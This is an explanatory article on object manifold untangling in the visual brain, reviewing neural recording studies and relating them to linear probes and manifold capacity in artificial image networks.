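# Object manifold untangling in visual neuroscience and the linear representation hypothesis

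## What does it mean to untangle an object?

In visual neuroscience, object manifold untangling is the theory that the brain recognises objects by rearranging the signals from the eye, stage by stage, until a weighted sum of neural activity is enough to tell one object from another. The theory concerns the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in primates. The chain runs from area V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT), its last purely visual area. *Untangling invariant object recognition*, a 2007 paper by the neuroscientists DiCarlo and Cox, introduced the name and set out the geometric argument.

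Researchers who study artificial neural networks ask a similar question. They fit simple classifiers, called linear probes, to a network's inner layers to find out what information can easily be read from them. Many of them also hold that networks represent features as directions in the space of activity, a family of claims called the linear representation hypothesis. Both fields use flat boundaries in high-dimensional spaces. Vision is a good place to learn how these boundaries work because the objects being distinguished are familiar.

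### The invariance problem

DiCarlo and Cox use "object recognition" to mean the ability to tell a named object, or a category of objects, from everything else that might be in view, even as the object's appearance changes. A cup may move, turn, come closer, fall into shadow or be half hidden by a newspaper. Each change alters the image on the retina, and the changes combine, so one cup can produce an unlimited number of images and a viewer effectively never sees the same one twice. The invariance problem is that the visual system has to treat all these images as the same object without confusing any of them with images of something else.

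DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust argue in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (2012) that the hard part of recognizing objects is that the same object can produce different responses across the retina. They imagine a world where each object always produces the same response. An engineer there could read an object's identity directly from the retina's output, and the method would scale to an almost unlimited number of objects. By 2012, machines built for worlds like that already far outperformed human vision.

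### Points, surfaces and a flat boundary

The response of a group of neurons to an image can be described as a point in population space, which has one axis for each neuron. If an image makes one neuron fire 20 times a second and another fire 5 times, its point in the space of those two neurons is (20, 5). About a million ganglion cells carry the retina's output to the brain, so the retina's population space has about a million axes. The eye rests for roughly 300 milliseconds before it moves on, and each of these glimpses is one point in the space. DiCarlo and Cox use average firing rates and leave out timing and noise, which they regard as inessential to the argument.

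As a face turns slowly from left to right, its image changes smoothly, so the point travels along a curve. If the face also tilts up and down, the possible points fill a surface, and changes in position, size and lighting add further dimensions. The set of all points that one object can produce is its object manifold. It has far fewer dimensions than the space around it and is strongly curved in the retina's space. DiCarlo and Cox argue that background clutter generates manifolds of the same kind.

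Somewhere in the brain there must be neurons whose firing depends on whether the object is there. The simplest candidate multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total reaches a threshold. In the notation of Li, Cox and colleagues, in *What response properties do individual neurons need to underlie position and clutter*, a 2009 study from the same laboratory, such a linear readout computes

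f(x) = w·x + b

where x lists the activities of the neurons, w lists the weights and b sets the threshold. The object counts as present when f(x) is zero or more. The points where f(x) is exactly zero form a hyperplane: a line if there are two neurons, a plane if there are three, and the equivalent flat boundary in higher dimensions. Object manifolds are untangled if a hyperplane separates one object's manifold from the others', and tangled if no hyperplane does.

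### The 2007 argument

DiCarlo and Cox generated images of two faces, Joe and Sam, with mild changes of pose, position, size and lighting. Each image was 120 pixels by 120, and they treated the 14,400 pixels as a rough stand-in for the retina. They then looked for the three-dimensional view of this 14,400-dimensional space that best separated the two faces and their poses. Even in that view, the two faces' manifolds were still badly tangled.

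Yet the two manifolds never cross in the full space. They are like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, where every point belongs to one sheet or the other. An image of Joe is therefore never also an image of Sam, and the retina's activity is enough to determine which of them is there. But this information is "badly formatted", so a weighted sum cannot extract it.

DiCarlo and Cox acknowledge an exception to this argument. Two objects can produce the same image when they are heavily occluded or seen from a severely foreshortened angle. Their manifolds then touch, and no change of format can separate them, so the viewer needs prior assumptions about what is likely to be there. DiCarlo and Cox consider such cases untypical of everyday recognition. That is plausible, but it is a premise about ordinary seeing that does not follow from the geometry.

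If the information is already in the retina, one could say that the brain applies a very complicated decision rule to the retinal image, or that it transforms the image in steps and then applies a simple rule. DiCarlo and Cox concede that, computationally, the difference is "largely terminology", since a chain of transformations followed by a linear readout is itself one complicated rule. They prefer the second description because it matches the anatomy, a series of areas each feeding the next, and because a single neuron can carry out the final step. Cox's doctoral thesis, *Reverse Engineering Object Recognition* (2007), compares the first approach to trying to swallow the problem whole.

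On this account, the ventral stream reformats the information it receives until simple weighted sums can recover object identity. It cannot add information about the object, because later areas receive only what earlier ones pass on about the image. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust make this point explicitly. Recordings from IT fit the account, though in 2007 its proponents could only suggest how cortex might do the reformatting.

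### An example with three neurons

Two neurons, two objects and two poses are enough to show a tangle. Object A produces the activities (0,0) in pose 1 and (1,1) in pose 2. Object B produces (0,1) in pose 1 and (1,0) in pose 2. These four points are the corners of a square, and each object's points are at opposite corners. No straight line separates A's points from B's. If one did, the midpoint of A's points would lie on A's side and the midpoint of B's points on B's side, but both midpoints are (½, ½).

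Now add a third neuron whose activity is the product of the first two.

| Object and pose | r1 | r2 | r3 = r1 × r2 | r1 + r2 − 2·r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pose 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, pose 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, pose 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, pose 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted sum in the last column is 0 for A and 1 for B, whatever the pose. A neuron with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of ½ would therefore fire for B but not for A. The third neuron added no information, since r1 and r2 determine r3. It changed only what a weighted sum can distinguish. For both objects, r1 alone still gives the pose, with 0 for pose 1 and 1 for pose 2.

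This pattern is called exclusive-or, or XOR. Li and Wang (2023), in *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling*, use it to argue that untangling depends largely on extra dimensions. They distinguish embedding manifolds in a higher-dimensional space, which pushes different objects apart, from flattening them, which smooths out the variation within each object. Adding the third neuron is a form of embedding. The example counts against their view that the added dimensions are more fundamental than the nonlinearity. If the third neuron computed r1 + r2, the space would gain an axis, but the four points would still lie in a single plane and be as inseparable as before. The extra axis helps because the neuron multiplies r1 and r2 instead of taking a weighted sum. Li and Wang's own version of the example also gets its third coordinate from a nonlinear operation on the first two.

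XOR also exposes the theory's most important assumption, that the readout is linear. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* examines a navigation task in which the rewarded direction depended on an XOR of two cues. It explains that a linear decoder cannot recover that direction from cells that each carry only one cue, but can from cells that combine the two nonlinearly. The paper adds that the brain has mechanisms that could support nonlinear decoding, in which case the single-cue cells would be enough. Whether a code is "untangled" therefore depends on the kind of readout. DiCarlo and Cox chose a linear one because it requires so little computation from the neurons downstream.

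### Flattened and collapsed codes

In the textbook picture of IT, a neuron responds to one object and keeps responding equally however that object moves or turns. A population of such neurons would form a collapsed code, in which each object manifold shrinks to a single point. Identity would be trivial to read out, but all other information about the object would be lost. In the three-neuron example, a collapsed code would keep only the sum r1 + r2 − 2·r3, which is 0 for A and 1 for B, so downstream neurons could not recover the pose.

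A flattened code also separates the objects, but it leaves each manifold spread out. DiCarlo and Cox simulated 500 neurons. Each preferred Joe or Sam, with varying strength, and had a broad preferred range of pose, position and size. The two manifolds were gently curved sheets, side by side and aligned, so one direction through the space separated the faces, while position along other directions varied with pose. A second simulation, with perfectly invariant neurons, separated the faces equally well but lost the information about pose. The simulations show that a flattened code would separate the faces and preserve pose, but DiCarlo and Cox put the neurons' response properties in by hand and say that they did not know how to produce such neurons from real images.

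This contrast explains why DiCarlo and Cox look at populations. A neuron in the flattened code responds less when its preferred face turns away, so it falls short of the textbook standard. But this variation is useful because it carries information about the face's pose, which becomes clear only across the population. DiCarlo and Cox compare studying single IT neurons to studying feathers to understand flight. Cox's thesis adds that limited invariance in single neurons is an advantage only if the manifolds are nearly flat and coordinated with one another. V1 neurons are also sensitive to position, but their manifolds remain tangled.

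The same idea applies to more than two objects. DiCarlo and Cox also drew five flat manifolds in a seven-dimensional space. The manifolds look mixed together from some angles, but from others a plane separates one object from the rest, and from another the poses of all five line up. A readout neuron's weights amount to a choice of angle, so different neurons can read different information from the same population at the same time.

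Later work has turned the contrast into numbers. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, vary one property of a scene, such as pose, and measure how the population's activity changes. Let a be the variance this causes along directions that other properties also use, b the variance it causes elsewhere, and c the variance that the other properties cause. Then

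factorization = 1 − a/(a + b)

invariance = 1 − (a + b)/(a + b + c)

High invariance means that changes in pose barely change the population response, as in a collapsed code. High factorization means that pose changes the response along directions separate from those that encode identity, so it does not disturb the readout of identity. Factorization is slightly less strict than flattening, because the responses to different poses may form any shape within those directions. A code can score high on both measures, and in monkey recordings both invariance and factorization rose from V4 to IT. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) likewise finds that linear readout of properties such as size and position becomes more efficient from pixels to V4 to IT.

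### Patterns that cannot occur

A hyperplane seems a crude way to identify an object, and one might expect it to produce constant false alarms. It divides the whole space in two, so every point on Joe's side counts as Joe, even points very far from any image of him.

DiCarlo and Cox answer that most of that space is empty, because most patterns of activity cannot occur. Firing rates have a minimum and a maximum, which confines the population's activity to a box. Neurons also share inputs, so their activities depend on one another, which restricts the possible patterns much further. To illustrate, they simulated three neurons with overlapping preferences for a two-dimensional stimulus. Every pattern those neurons could produce lay on one curved sheet inside the three-dimensional space, and none fell in the far regions on the "object present" side of the plane.

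Likewise, in the three-neuron example, only four of the eight possible on-off patterns ever appear. The pattern (1,1,0) would give a sum of 2 and count as B, but no stimulus can produce it because the third neuron fires whenever the first two both do.

This resolves the problem of impossible patterns, but not that of possible patterns that belong to another object. An object C shown to the three-neuron population would have to produce one of the same four patterns, and the readout would label it A or B. Only tests with more faces can show whether a hyperplane for Joe also excludes the faces of strangers.

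### Core recognition and tolerance

The 2007 paper covered only what it called the core of recognition, the ability to report what an object is after one glimpse of under 300 milliseconds. In their 2012 review, DiCarlo and colleagues defined core object recognition as the ability to tell an object from all others, across changes of position, size, viewpoint and background, after less than 200 milliseconds of viewing and with no advance cue about which object to expect or where. This viewing time is consistent with reaction times to a single image, which are as short as 250 milliseconds in monkeys and about 350 in humans, including the time taken to make the response.

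The definition makes the theory easier to test but also narrower, because it limits untangling to the first quick pass through the visual system. It excludes tasks such as searching a crowded scene or working out a half-hidden shape. DiCarlo and Cox had acknowledged that these tasks may need signals to travel back from higher areas to lower ones.

DiCarlo and Cox had argued in 2007 that single neurons need not be invariant, and the review identified tolerance as the property they need instead. An invariant neuron gives the same response to its preferred object wherever the object appears. A tolerant neuron may respond much less when the object moves, but it only has to keep the same order of preference among objects, and only over a limited range of positions. The order stays the same if the neuron's response is the product of one factor for shape and another for position, because moving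 the objects then scales all the responses by the same amount. The second neuron in the worked example is not tolerant, since it fires for B in pose 1 and for A in pose 2.

The case for tolerance comes largely from simulations by Li and colleagues. They built artificial populations in which every neuron preferred some object at some position, and varied how sharply responses fell off as the object moved. Over a wide range, the sharpness of the falloff made little difference to a linear readout that had to identify the object regardless of position. But a readout that had to identify the object at a particular position worked only with position-sensitive neurons. Across many other response functions, the population's performance was predicted well by whether neurons preserved their order of preference, and poorly by whether they preserved the size of their responses. Even so, not every neuron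 has to be tolerant, because others can compensate, as the third neuron does in the worked example.

Li and colleagues still see a role for invariance. They trained their readouts on examples that covered the test conditions. A readout that had to identify an object at a position where it had not been trained on that object would probably do better with neurons whose responses don't depend on position. They suggest that this may be why IT contains a mixture of sensitive and insensitive cells.

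## How strong is the evidence that the ventral stream does this?

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, had already tested whether a readout of real IT neurons could recognise objects at positions and sizes it had not been trained on. They showed two monkeys 77 greyscale pictures from eight categories, such as toys, faces, vehicles and food, for 93 milliseconds each. The monkeys only had to look at a central point. Each recording site in IT picked up spikes from a few neurons, and Hung and colleagues pooled more than 300 sites as if they had recorded them simultaneously.

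Each category had its own linear classifier, fitted to spike counts from 100 to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and the classifier with the largest output determined the answer. On presentations left out of the fitting, classifiers using 256 sites identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. With the same number of sites, classifiers identified the exact picture out of 77 on 72% of presentations, compared with 1.3% by chance. Spike counts from a single 12.5-millisecond slice, in which the average site fired 0.18 spikes, were enough to get the category right 70% of the time.

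These scores alone are weak evidence of untangling. Spike counts from 256 sites in four time bins form a space of 1,024 dimensions, and in any space of at least 76 dimensions a hyperplane can split almost any 77 points into any two groups. A test on 71 further sites gives stronger evidence. The classifier learned each object at one size and position, then categorised it at half or double the size, or shifted by two or four degrees, and accuracy fell by less than 10%. Other classifiers recovered the object's rough size and position from the same population, which is expected if the code flattens object manifolds but not if it collapses them.

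Hung and colleagues also tried nonlinear classifiers, which did no better than linear ones with more than 64 sites. If much of the identity information in IT were still tangled, the nonlinear classifiers should have done better. This result is suggestive but not decisive, because flexible classifiers need many examples and some pictures appeared only about ten times. The tests also did not vary pose, lighting or background, and Hung and colleagues note that simple properties such as brightness and contrast partly revealed an object's category.

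### Telling images apart is not enough

Decoding accuracy can be a misleading measure of untangling. In the brain scans from THINGS, a public collection of brain recordings from people looking at photographs, classifiers tell repeated photographs apart best from activity in early visual cortex, at the start of the ventral stream. This doesn't contradict the theory that untangling increases along the stream, because a repeated photograph produces nearly the same retinal image every time. Each picture is therefore a single point blurred by noise, with no manifold to untangle. A test of untangling has to include different images of the same object.

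Hung and colleagues argue that V1 would fail such a test because its neurons could distinguish the pictures, but not after the pictures had moved. They did not record from V1 but relied on a computer model of the ventral stream, in which units resembling V1 cells lacked tolerance to position and size while units near the top had it. This comparison of model units does not show how accurately a classifier could identify objects from V1 activity. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports recordings from V1 in rats. Classifiers had to recognise objects in views not used in training. They did best with neurons from LL, a lateral visual area, and significantly better with LL than with V1 when position, size or rotation changed.

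In monkeys, the best comparison is between V4 and IT. Rust and DiCarlo's *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates* (2010) found that the two areas encoded natural images about equally well, but that objects could be distinguished better from IT responses across changes in position, size and context. Since V4 did not lack information about the images, this difference supports the idea that IT reformats that information. Rust and DiCarlo attribute the improvement to two properties of single neurons. IT cells' responses are less affected by these changes, partly because their receptive fields are larger, and the cells better preserve their ranking of objects across the changes. Li and colleagues' simulations had identified the second property as important.

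V4 does some untangling. Most V4 sites respond more to natural textures than to noise, but a change in contrast can cancel the difference, so a single site's response is ambiguous. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) reports that a linear decoder could reliably tell faint textures from high-contrast noise after the direction in population space that corresponds to contrast was removed. The stimuli were textures rather than objects, but the geometry is the one DiCarlo and Cox described.

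None of these experiments recorded responses to the same objects in all four areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT). The evidence for untangling "stage by stage" is therefore good for the step from V4 to IT but weaker for the earlier steps.

### Matching human mistakes

An accurate readout may still differ from the one the brain uses. A stricter test is whether the readout also does worse on the tasks people find hard. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, rendered 64 objects, eight from each of eight categories, in 5,760 images. At the lowest of three levels of variation, each object kept a standard view and only the background changed. At the higher levels, the object's position, size and pose also changed. 104 people saw each image for 100 milliseconds and chose which of eight categories, eight cars or eight faces had appeared.

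This gave 64 tests, such as telling one car from seven others at medium variation. Majaj and colleagues scored each test with a standard measure of sensitivity,

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

where H is how often people chose the target when it was there, F is how often they chose it when it was not, and Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is guessing, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to 84% correct when guessing would give 50%. People averaged 3.46 for categories, 1.49 for cars and 0.50 for faces, so the tests ranged from trivial to nearly impossible.

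Majaj and colleagues then recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two monkeys viewed the images. They fitted linear classifiers to average firing rates between 70 and 170 milliseconds, calculated each classifier's d′ on new images, and correlated these 64 predictions with the human scores. A typical individual's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of the whole group. With about 100 sites or more, the IT readout agreed with the group as well as individual people did. None of the readouts of V4, pixels or simulated V1 cells came close.

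Readouts from V4 did worse than people when the view varied widely, but better than people on some tests where the view was fixed. A tangled code should produce this pattern, because a fixed view covers only a small patch of an object's manifold, and a hyperplane can separate small patches even when the whole manifolds are tangled. Majaj and colleagues estimate that about 22,000 V4 sites would match people's typical accuracy, but adding sites would not make the pattern across tests match people's.

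By one estimate, about 60,000 single neurons in IT would match both the pattern and the accuracy of human performance. The calculation starts with 529 sites. This number is doubled because each site mixes several neurons, then multiplied by 60 because the recordings averaged many presentations, whereas a person sees each image once. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the 168 recorded sites and assumes that monkeys and people find the same tests hard.

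More elaborate readouts did not improve the match. Majaj and colleagues tried using finer spike timing, using correlations between neurons, and restricting face tasks to sites that probably belonged to "face patches", regions of IT rich in face-selective cells. They say their results do not rule these ideas out. The posterior, central and anterior parts of IT performed alike, which does not fit well with gradual untangling. But only 17 of the sites were anterior, so the study could have missed a real difference.

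### How cortex might untangle objects

In their 2012 review, DiCarlo and colleagues proposed a mechanism they called local subspace untangling. They compare the ventral stream to an assembly line. Each small patch of cortex receives between one thousand and ten thousand inputs from the area before it, and makes objects slightly less tangled within the part of the image that those inputs cover. Most patches receive input from too little of the image to untangle a whole object, and none needs information about what an object is. They hypothesize that repeating this procedure across each area and from one area to the next produces untangled objects in IT.

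Part of the work would come from the way neurons respond. In the models that DiCarlo and colleagues have in mind, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a nonlinearity such as a threshold, and divides the result by the activity of its neighbours. The division is called normalisation. One common form is

rᵢ = uᵢ / (s + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ·uⱼ), with uᵢ = g(wᵢ·x)

where x lists the inputs, wᵢ the neuron's weights and vᵢⱼ the influence of neighbour j, g is the nonlinearity and s is a constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Like the multiplying neuron in the three-neuron example, such units can separate what a weighted sum of the inputs cannot. DiCarlo and colleagues point to models in which they make objects easier to decode even with random weights. V1 also has room to spread the manifolds out, with roughly thirty times as many output neurons as it has inputs.

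Each patch would also tune its weights to the patterns that natural images produce, so that it does not waste its range of firing rates on patterns that never occur. Rust and DiCarlo offer some support for this. When they scrambled natural images while preserving certain statistics, IT responses changed much more than V4 responses. This suggests that IT neurons depend more than V4 neurons do on the combinations of features found in real scenes.

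The most distinctive part of the proposal is that the ventral stream learns from the timing of images. This learning needs no labels, because images that follow each other closely usually show the same object. A patch of cortex that learns to respond similarly to successive images will therefore tend to become tolerant to changes in an object's appearance. Eye movements alone provide many opportunities to learn this, since DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that they shift an image across the retina about 100 million times a year.

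This idea predicts that if a cup always turned into a dog as it moved from the centre of view to the left, neurons would begin to treat a cup in the centre and a dog on the left as the same thing. DiCarlo and colleagues report that experiments in monkeys using similar artificial sequences supported this prediction. Changing which images followed each other across positions and sizes quickly destroyed the existing tolerance of IT neurons or built new tolerance, depending on the sequence. Similar manipulations changed what people perceived. To connect the two findings, Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior*, combined a model of how single IT neurons change with experience and an existing model of how IT activity leads to recognition. They used the combined model to predict how unlabelled visual experience alters human performance.

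Of the three mechanisms, learning from time has the best support, because experimenters changed the proposed cause and saw the effect. But it cannot work one object at a time. Hung and colleagues compared responses at 13 sites to objects the monkey had never seen and objects it had seen thousands of times, and found no significant difference in tolerance to position and size. What the monkeys had learned must have carried over from other objects with similar features, unless some of the tolerance is innate. DiCarlo and colleagues themselves describe the whole scheme as speculation and say it will not be falsifiable until someone turns it into a working algorithm.

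### Hard images take longer

The 2012 review treated a single forward sweep through the ventral stream as the simplest explanation of core recognition. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical* (2019), Kar, Kubilius and colleagues looked for images of objects that such a sweep might fail to recognise, using AlexNet, an eight-layer artificial network whose signals only travel forwards. Among 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, they identified 266 that monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 control images on which the two performed about equally.

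They recorded from 424 IT sites in two monkeys and fitted separate linear classifiers to each 10-millisecond window of activity. The classifiers typically matched the monkeys' accuracy 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and 145 milliseconds after for hard images. Neurons began responding to both sets at the same time, so a later response onset doesn't explain the delay. The delay also appeared when the monkeys viewed the images passively, and in two other monkeys with no training on the task.

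Kar and colleagues attribute the extra time to recurrent circuits, in which signals loop within an area or return from a later area to an earlier one. They also tested masking, in which a scrambled image follows each image and is thought to interrupt recurrent processing. Masking impaired recognition of the hard images more than the easier ones when the first image lasted 167 milliseconds or less, but this difference disappeared at 267 milliseconds. The evidence is good but indirect, since neither timing nor masking isolates the circuits responsible.

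These results weaken the idea that the brain always untangles objects in one pass, but they leave most of the untangling theory intact. A linear readout of IT eventually matched the monkeys on about 91% of the hard images, so the brain still arrives at an untangled code. Networks with more layers than AlexNet, and one with recurrent connections, were better at predicting late IT activity, so recurrence in the brain may serve some of the same function as extra layers in a network.

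They also found that classifiers fitted to activity from about 100 to 130 milliseconds did not work on later activity, so the separating hyperplane moves. This is a bigger problem for a simple readout, because a downstream neuron with fixed weights could not read both periods equally well. The neuron could still succeed by adding up activity over a longer period, as Majaj and colleagues did with their 100-millisecond window.

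IT also takes time to compensate for changes of pose. Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from 111 neurons while monkeys viewed 45 unfamiliar objects, each from the side and turned by about 45 degrees. At first the neurons' responses depended on the view, and differences between pixels could explain this dependence. Later the responses signalled the object's identity regardless of view. The shift was strongest for objects that resembled one another and whose outlines shortened most as they turned, where one would expect the manifolds to be most tangled.

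### Shape and category

Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership*, found little sign that IT sorts objects by meaning, though Hung and colleagues' score of 94% for categories might suggest that it does. They recorded the responses of 94 neurons to 213 pictures and grouped the pictures by how similar the responses were. Animate things made up about 40% of each of the two broadest groups, but objects that covered a large area made up more than 60% of one and only about 20% of the other. Faces ended up near a cup, a ball and a sea urchin, which are also round. There were only a few cases, such as four-limbed animals and birds, where meaning explained something that visual similarity could not.

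This does not count against untangling itself, which does not require a cup's representation to lie closer to a plate's than to a ball's. A hyperplane can separate a category from other objects even when the category's members do not form a cluster. Baldassi and colleagues also showed all their objects at one size, so their groupings provide little evidence about tolerance.

The finding makes category scores weaker evidence. Members of a category often look alike, so a classifier can succeed by using shape. When Hung and colleagues replaced their categories with arbitrary sets of objects, accuracy dropped substantially, as expected if the classifier had relied heavily on visual similarity. Recognising a particular object across changes in its appearance is a better test.

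### Does the brain use a weighted sum?

In all the decoding experiments, the researchers chose the readout weights. As Hung and colleagues note, the success of a linear readout of IT does not establish that any neuron performs it. The match with human performance makes it more credible that neurons do, but a different readout could produce the same pattern of successes and errors.

Interventions show that IT matters for recognition. DiCarlo and colleagues review studies in which damaging or inactivating IT selectively impaired monkeys' ability to tell complex objects apart, whereas damage near the start of the ventral stream caused blindness in part of the visual field. The deficits after IT damage were sometimes mild, and one study found none. DiCarlo and colleagues suspect this was because of the tasks, some of which did not require the monkeys to recognise objects across changes in appearance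 and so allowed simpler strategies. Artificially activating IT neurons also predictably biases what monkeys report seeing. In people, magnetic pulses over parts of the ventral stream can disrupt particular abilities, such as telling faces apart.

These results make it unlikely that the rest of the brain ignores the object information in IT. They do not show how the brain reads out that information, because losing IT would harm a nonlinear readout as much as a linear one. A sharper experiment would shift the population's activity across the proposed hyperplane, and then shift it equally far parallel to the hyperplane. If the brain relies on the weighted sum that defines the hyperplane, only the first shift should change which object the monkey reports.

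## Do artificial networks untangle their inputs layer by layer?

Recording from every stage of a brain's visual system is hard, but anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read the activity of every unit in every layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) used this access to measure how well each layer of an image classifier supports a linear readout.

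### The linear probe of 2016

Let h be the list of activities in one hidden layer. The probe for that layer computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights for each class and b holds one constant for each class. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the most probable class is the probe's answer. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the boundary between any two classes is still a hyperplane.

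Alain and Bengio fitted W and b to labelled images while keeping the network frozen. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take a reading without changing what they measure. The fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and a high error is unlikely to result from poor optimization.

Their reason for expecting anything interesting came from information theory. If Z depends on X only through Y, the data processing inequality states that

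I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let X be whether a photograph shows a lion, Y an early layer and Z a later one. The later layer cannot carry more information about the lion than the early layer does. If a probe does better on the later layer, the improvement must come from the format of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw computer code for the image. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time.

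DiCarlo and Cox had made the same argument about the retina. The argument also conflicts with Alain and Bengio's remark that a probe tests whether information about some factor is "present" in part of a network, because a linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum can extract that information.

The main results came from ResNet-50, a network with 16 blocks of layers that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probes' error rate was 0.99 at the input, 0.76 after the seventh block, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth. It rose only once, by 0.01, at the eighth block.

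Part of this trend may arise because later probes received more numbers, which makes linear separation easier. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel (one filter's responses across the image) into a single number. That left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. If they pooled the input in the same way, the first probe received only three numbers, one for each colour. However, the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

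A fall in probe error across layers need not reflect learning. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, the error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained, mostly at the first step that set negative activities to zero. This agrees with the results from models with random weights that DiCarlo and colleagues cite.

### The same procedure in two fields

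Apart from practical details, this is how neuroscientists decode objects from IT.

| Step | Decoding from IT | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the system fixed | A monkey's brain, assumed stable during recording | A network with frozen weights |
| Measure responses to labelled images | Noisy spike counts from a few hundred sites | Exact activities, often pooled or sampled |
| Fit a classifier | Linear | Linear |
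| Test it | New presentations, sometimes at new sizes and positions | New images from the same classes |
| Compare stages | Usually V4 with IT | Every layer |

Alain and Bengio cite no neuroscience, although Hung and colleagues had published their IT study eleven years earlier. Two groups studying language also independently introduced linear probes of hidden layers in 2016, according to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (Stephenson, Feather and colleagues, 2020) later described probing vision networks and decoding the macaque ventral stream as the same measurement.

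The success of linear decoding is more of a discovery in monkey IT than in an image network. An image network's last layer is a linear classifier, and training adjusts all the earlier layers to make it succeed. Alain and Bengio call the rise in separability an "indirect consequence" of this. If a trained network's final features were not linearly separable, the network would perform badly. By contrast, researchers did not build a linear readout into the monkey's visual system.

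The gradual improvement across a network's layers is more informative than separability at the final layer, because training does not require the middle layers to be partly separable. Alain and Bengio were surprised by how regular the trend was.

### How many objects can a readout sort?

A probe's score also depends on the chosen labels. One layer may be better for telling dogs from cats, and another for telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Manifold capacity removes this dependence by testing arbitrary labels. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2015) introduced the theory, citing DiCarlo and Cox. Their *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) extended it to manifolds of any shape.

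Manifold capacity is defined for N neurons and P objects, each assigned to one of two groups with equal probability. A hyperplane separates the groups if every point on every object's manifold falls on the correct side. Such a hyperplane almost always exists when P/N is small and almost never exists when it is large. In large populations the change is abrupt, and manifold capacity is the value of P/N at which it happens.

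The highest capacity belongs to a fully collapsed code, in which each object is a single point. If the points have no special alignment, the number of groupings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce is

C(P, N) = 2 × [the sum of (P−1 choose k) for k = 0 to N−1]

Dividing C by the 2^P possible groupings gives the probability of getting at most N−1 heads in P−1 tosses of a fair coin. If P = 2N, this is the probability of getting fewer heads than tails in 2N−1 tosses, which is exactly ½. For large N, the share of heads is almost always close to half, so the probability is near 1 when P is clearly below 2N and near 0 when P is clearly above it. The capacity is therefore 2 objects per neuron.

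The formula agrees with the XOR example. An adjustable threshold in effect gives the readout one extra dimension, so P = 4 and N = 3 for the four corners of the square. The formula then gives 14 separable groupings out of a possible 16. The two missing ones are the XOR grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped.

At the other extreme, each object fills an unbounded flat sheet with D dimensions. If the weighted sum changes at all along a sheet, it must cross the threshold somewhere, so the weights have to be perpendicular to all D directions of every sheet. With sheets in random orientations, P objects use up PD of the N dimensions. In the N − PD dimensions that remain, each sheet looks like a single point, and the result for points applies:

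P = 2(N − PD), and therefore P/N = 2/(1 + 2D)

With 1,000 neurons and D = 5, a linear readout can sort about 180 objects, compared with 2,000 if each object is a point.

Most of this loss comes from the sheets' random orientations. If all the sheets shared the same five directions, as in an ideal flattened code, the weights would have to be orthogonal to only those five, and the same 1,000 neurons could sort 2 × 995 = 1,990 objects. A code can therefore preserve pose and still have almost the maximum capacity.

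Real manifolds have limited size, so their capacity lies between the two extremes. For randomly oriented line segments, Chung and colleagues found that

1/capacity = ½ + (2/π) × arctan R

where R is the segments' extent relative to the distance between their centres. Capacity falls from 2 for points to 1 at R = 1, and to ⅔ for endless lines.

For irregular manifolds, the theory calculates an effective dimension and radius from the points that determine the separating hyperplane. The capacity is then close to that of balls with the same dimension and radius. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, point out that a manifold with a few large dimensions can have the same capacity as one with many small dimensions, so equally separable manifolds can differ in geometry.

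### Capacity in trained networks

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to AlexNet and two deeper image networks. The first manifolds it tested were whole classes of photographs, such as photographs of giant pandas, which vary more than views of a single object. If each class were M unrelated points, the capacity would be 2/M classes per neuron. The measured capacity was close to this baseline in the pixels and about ten times higher in the last layers. With roughly 1,000 photographs in a class, that is still only about 20 classes per 1,000 neurons.

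They also made smooth manifolds by shifting or distorting single photographs. These manifolds are closer to what DiCarlo and Cox had in mind. For the largest distortions they tested, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer.

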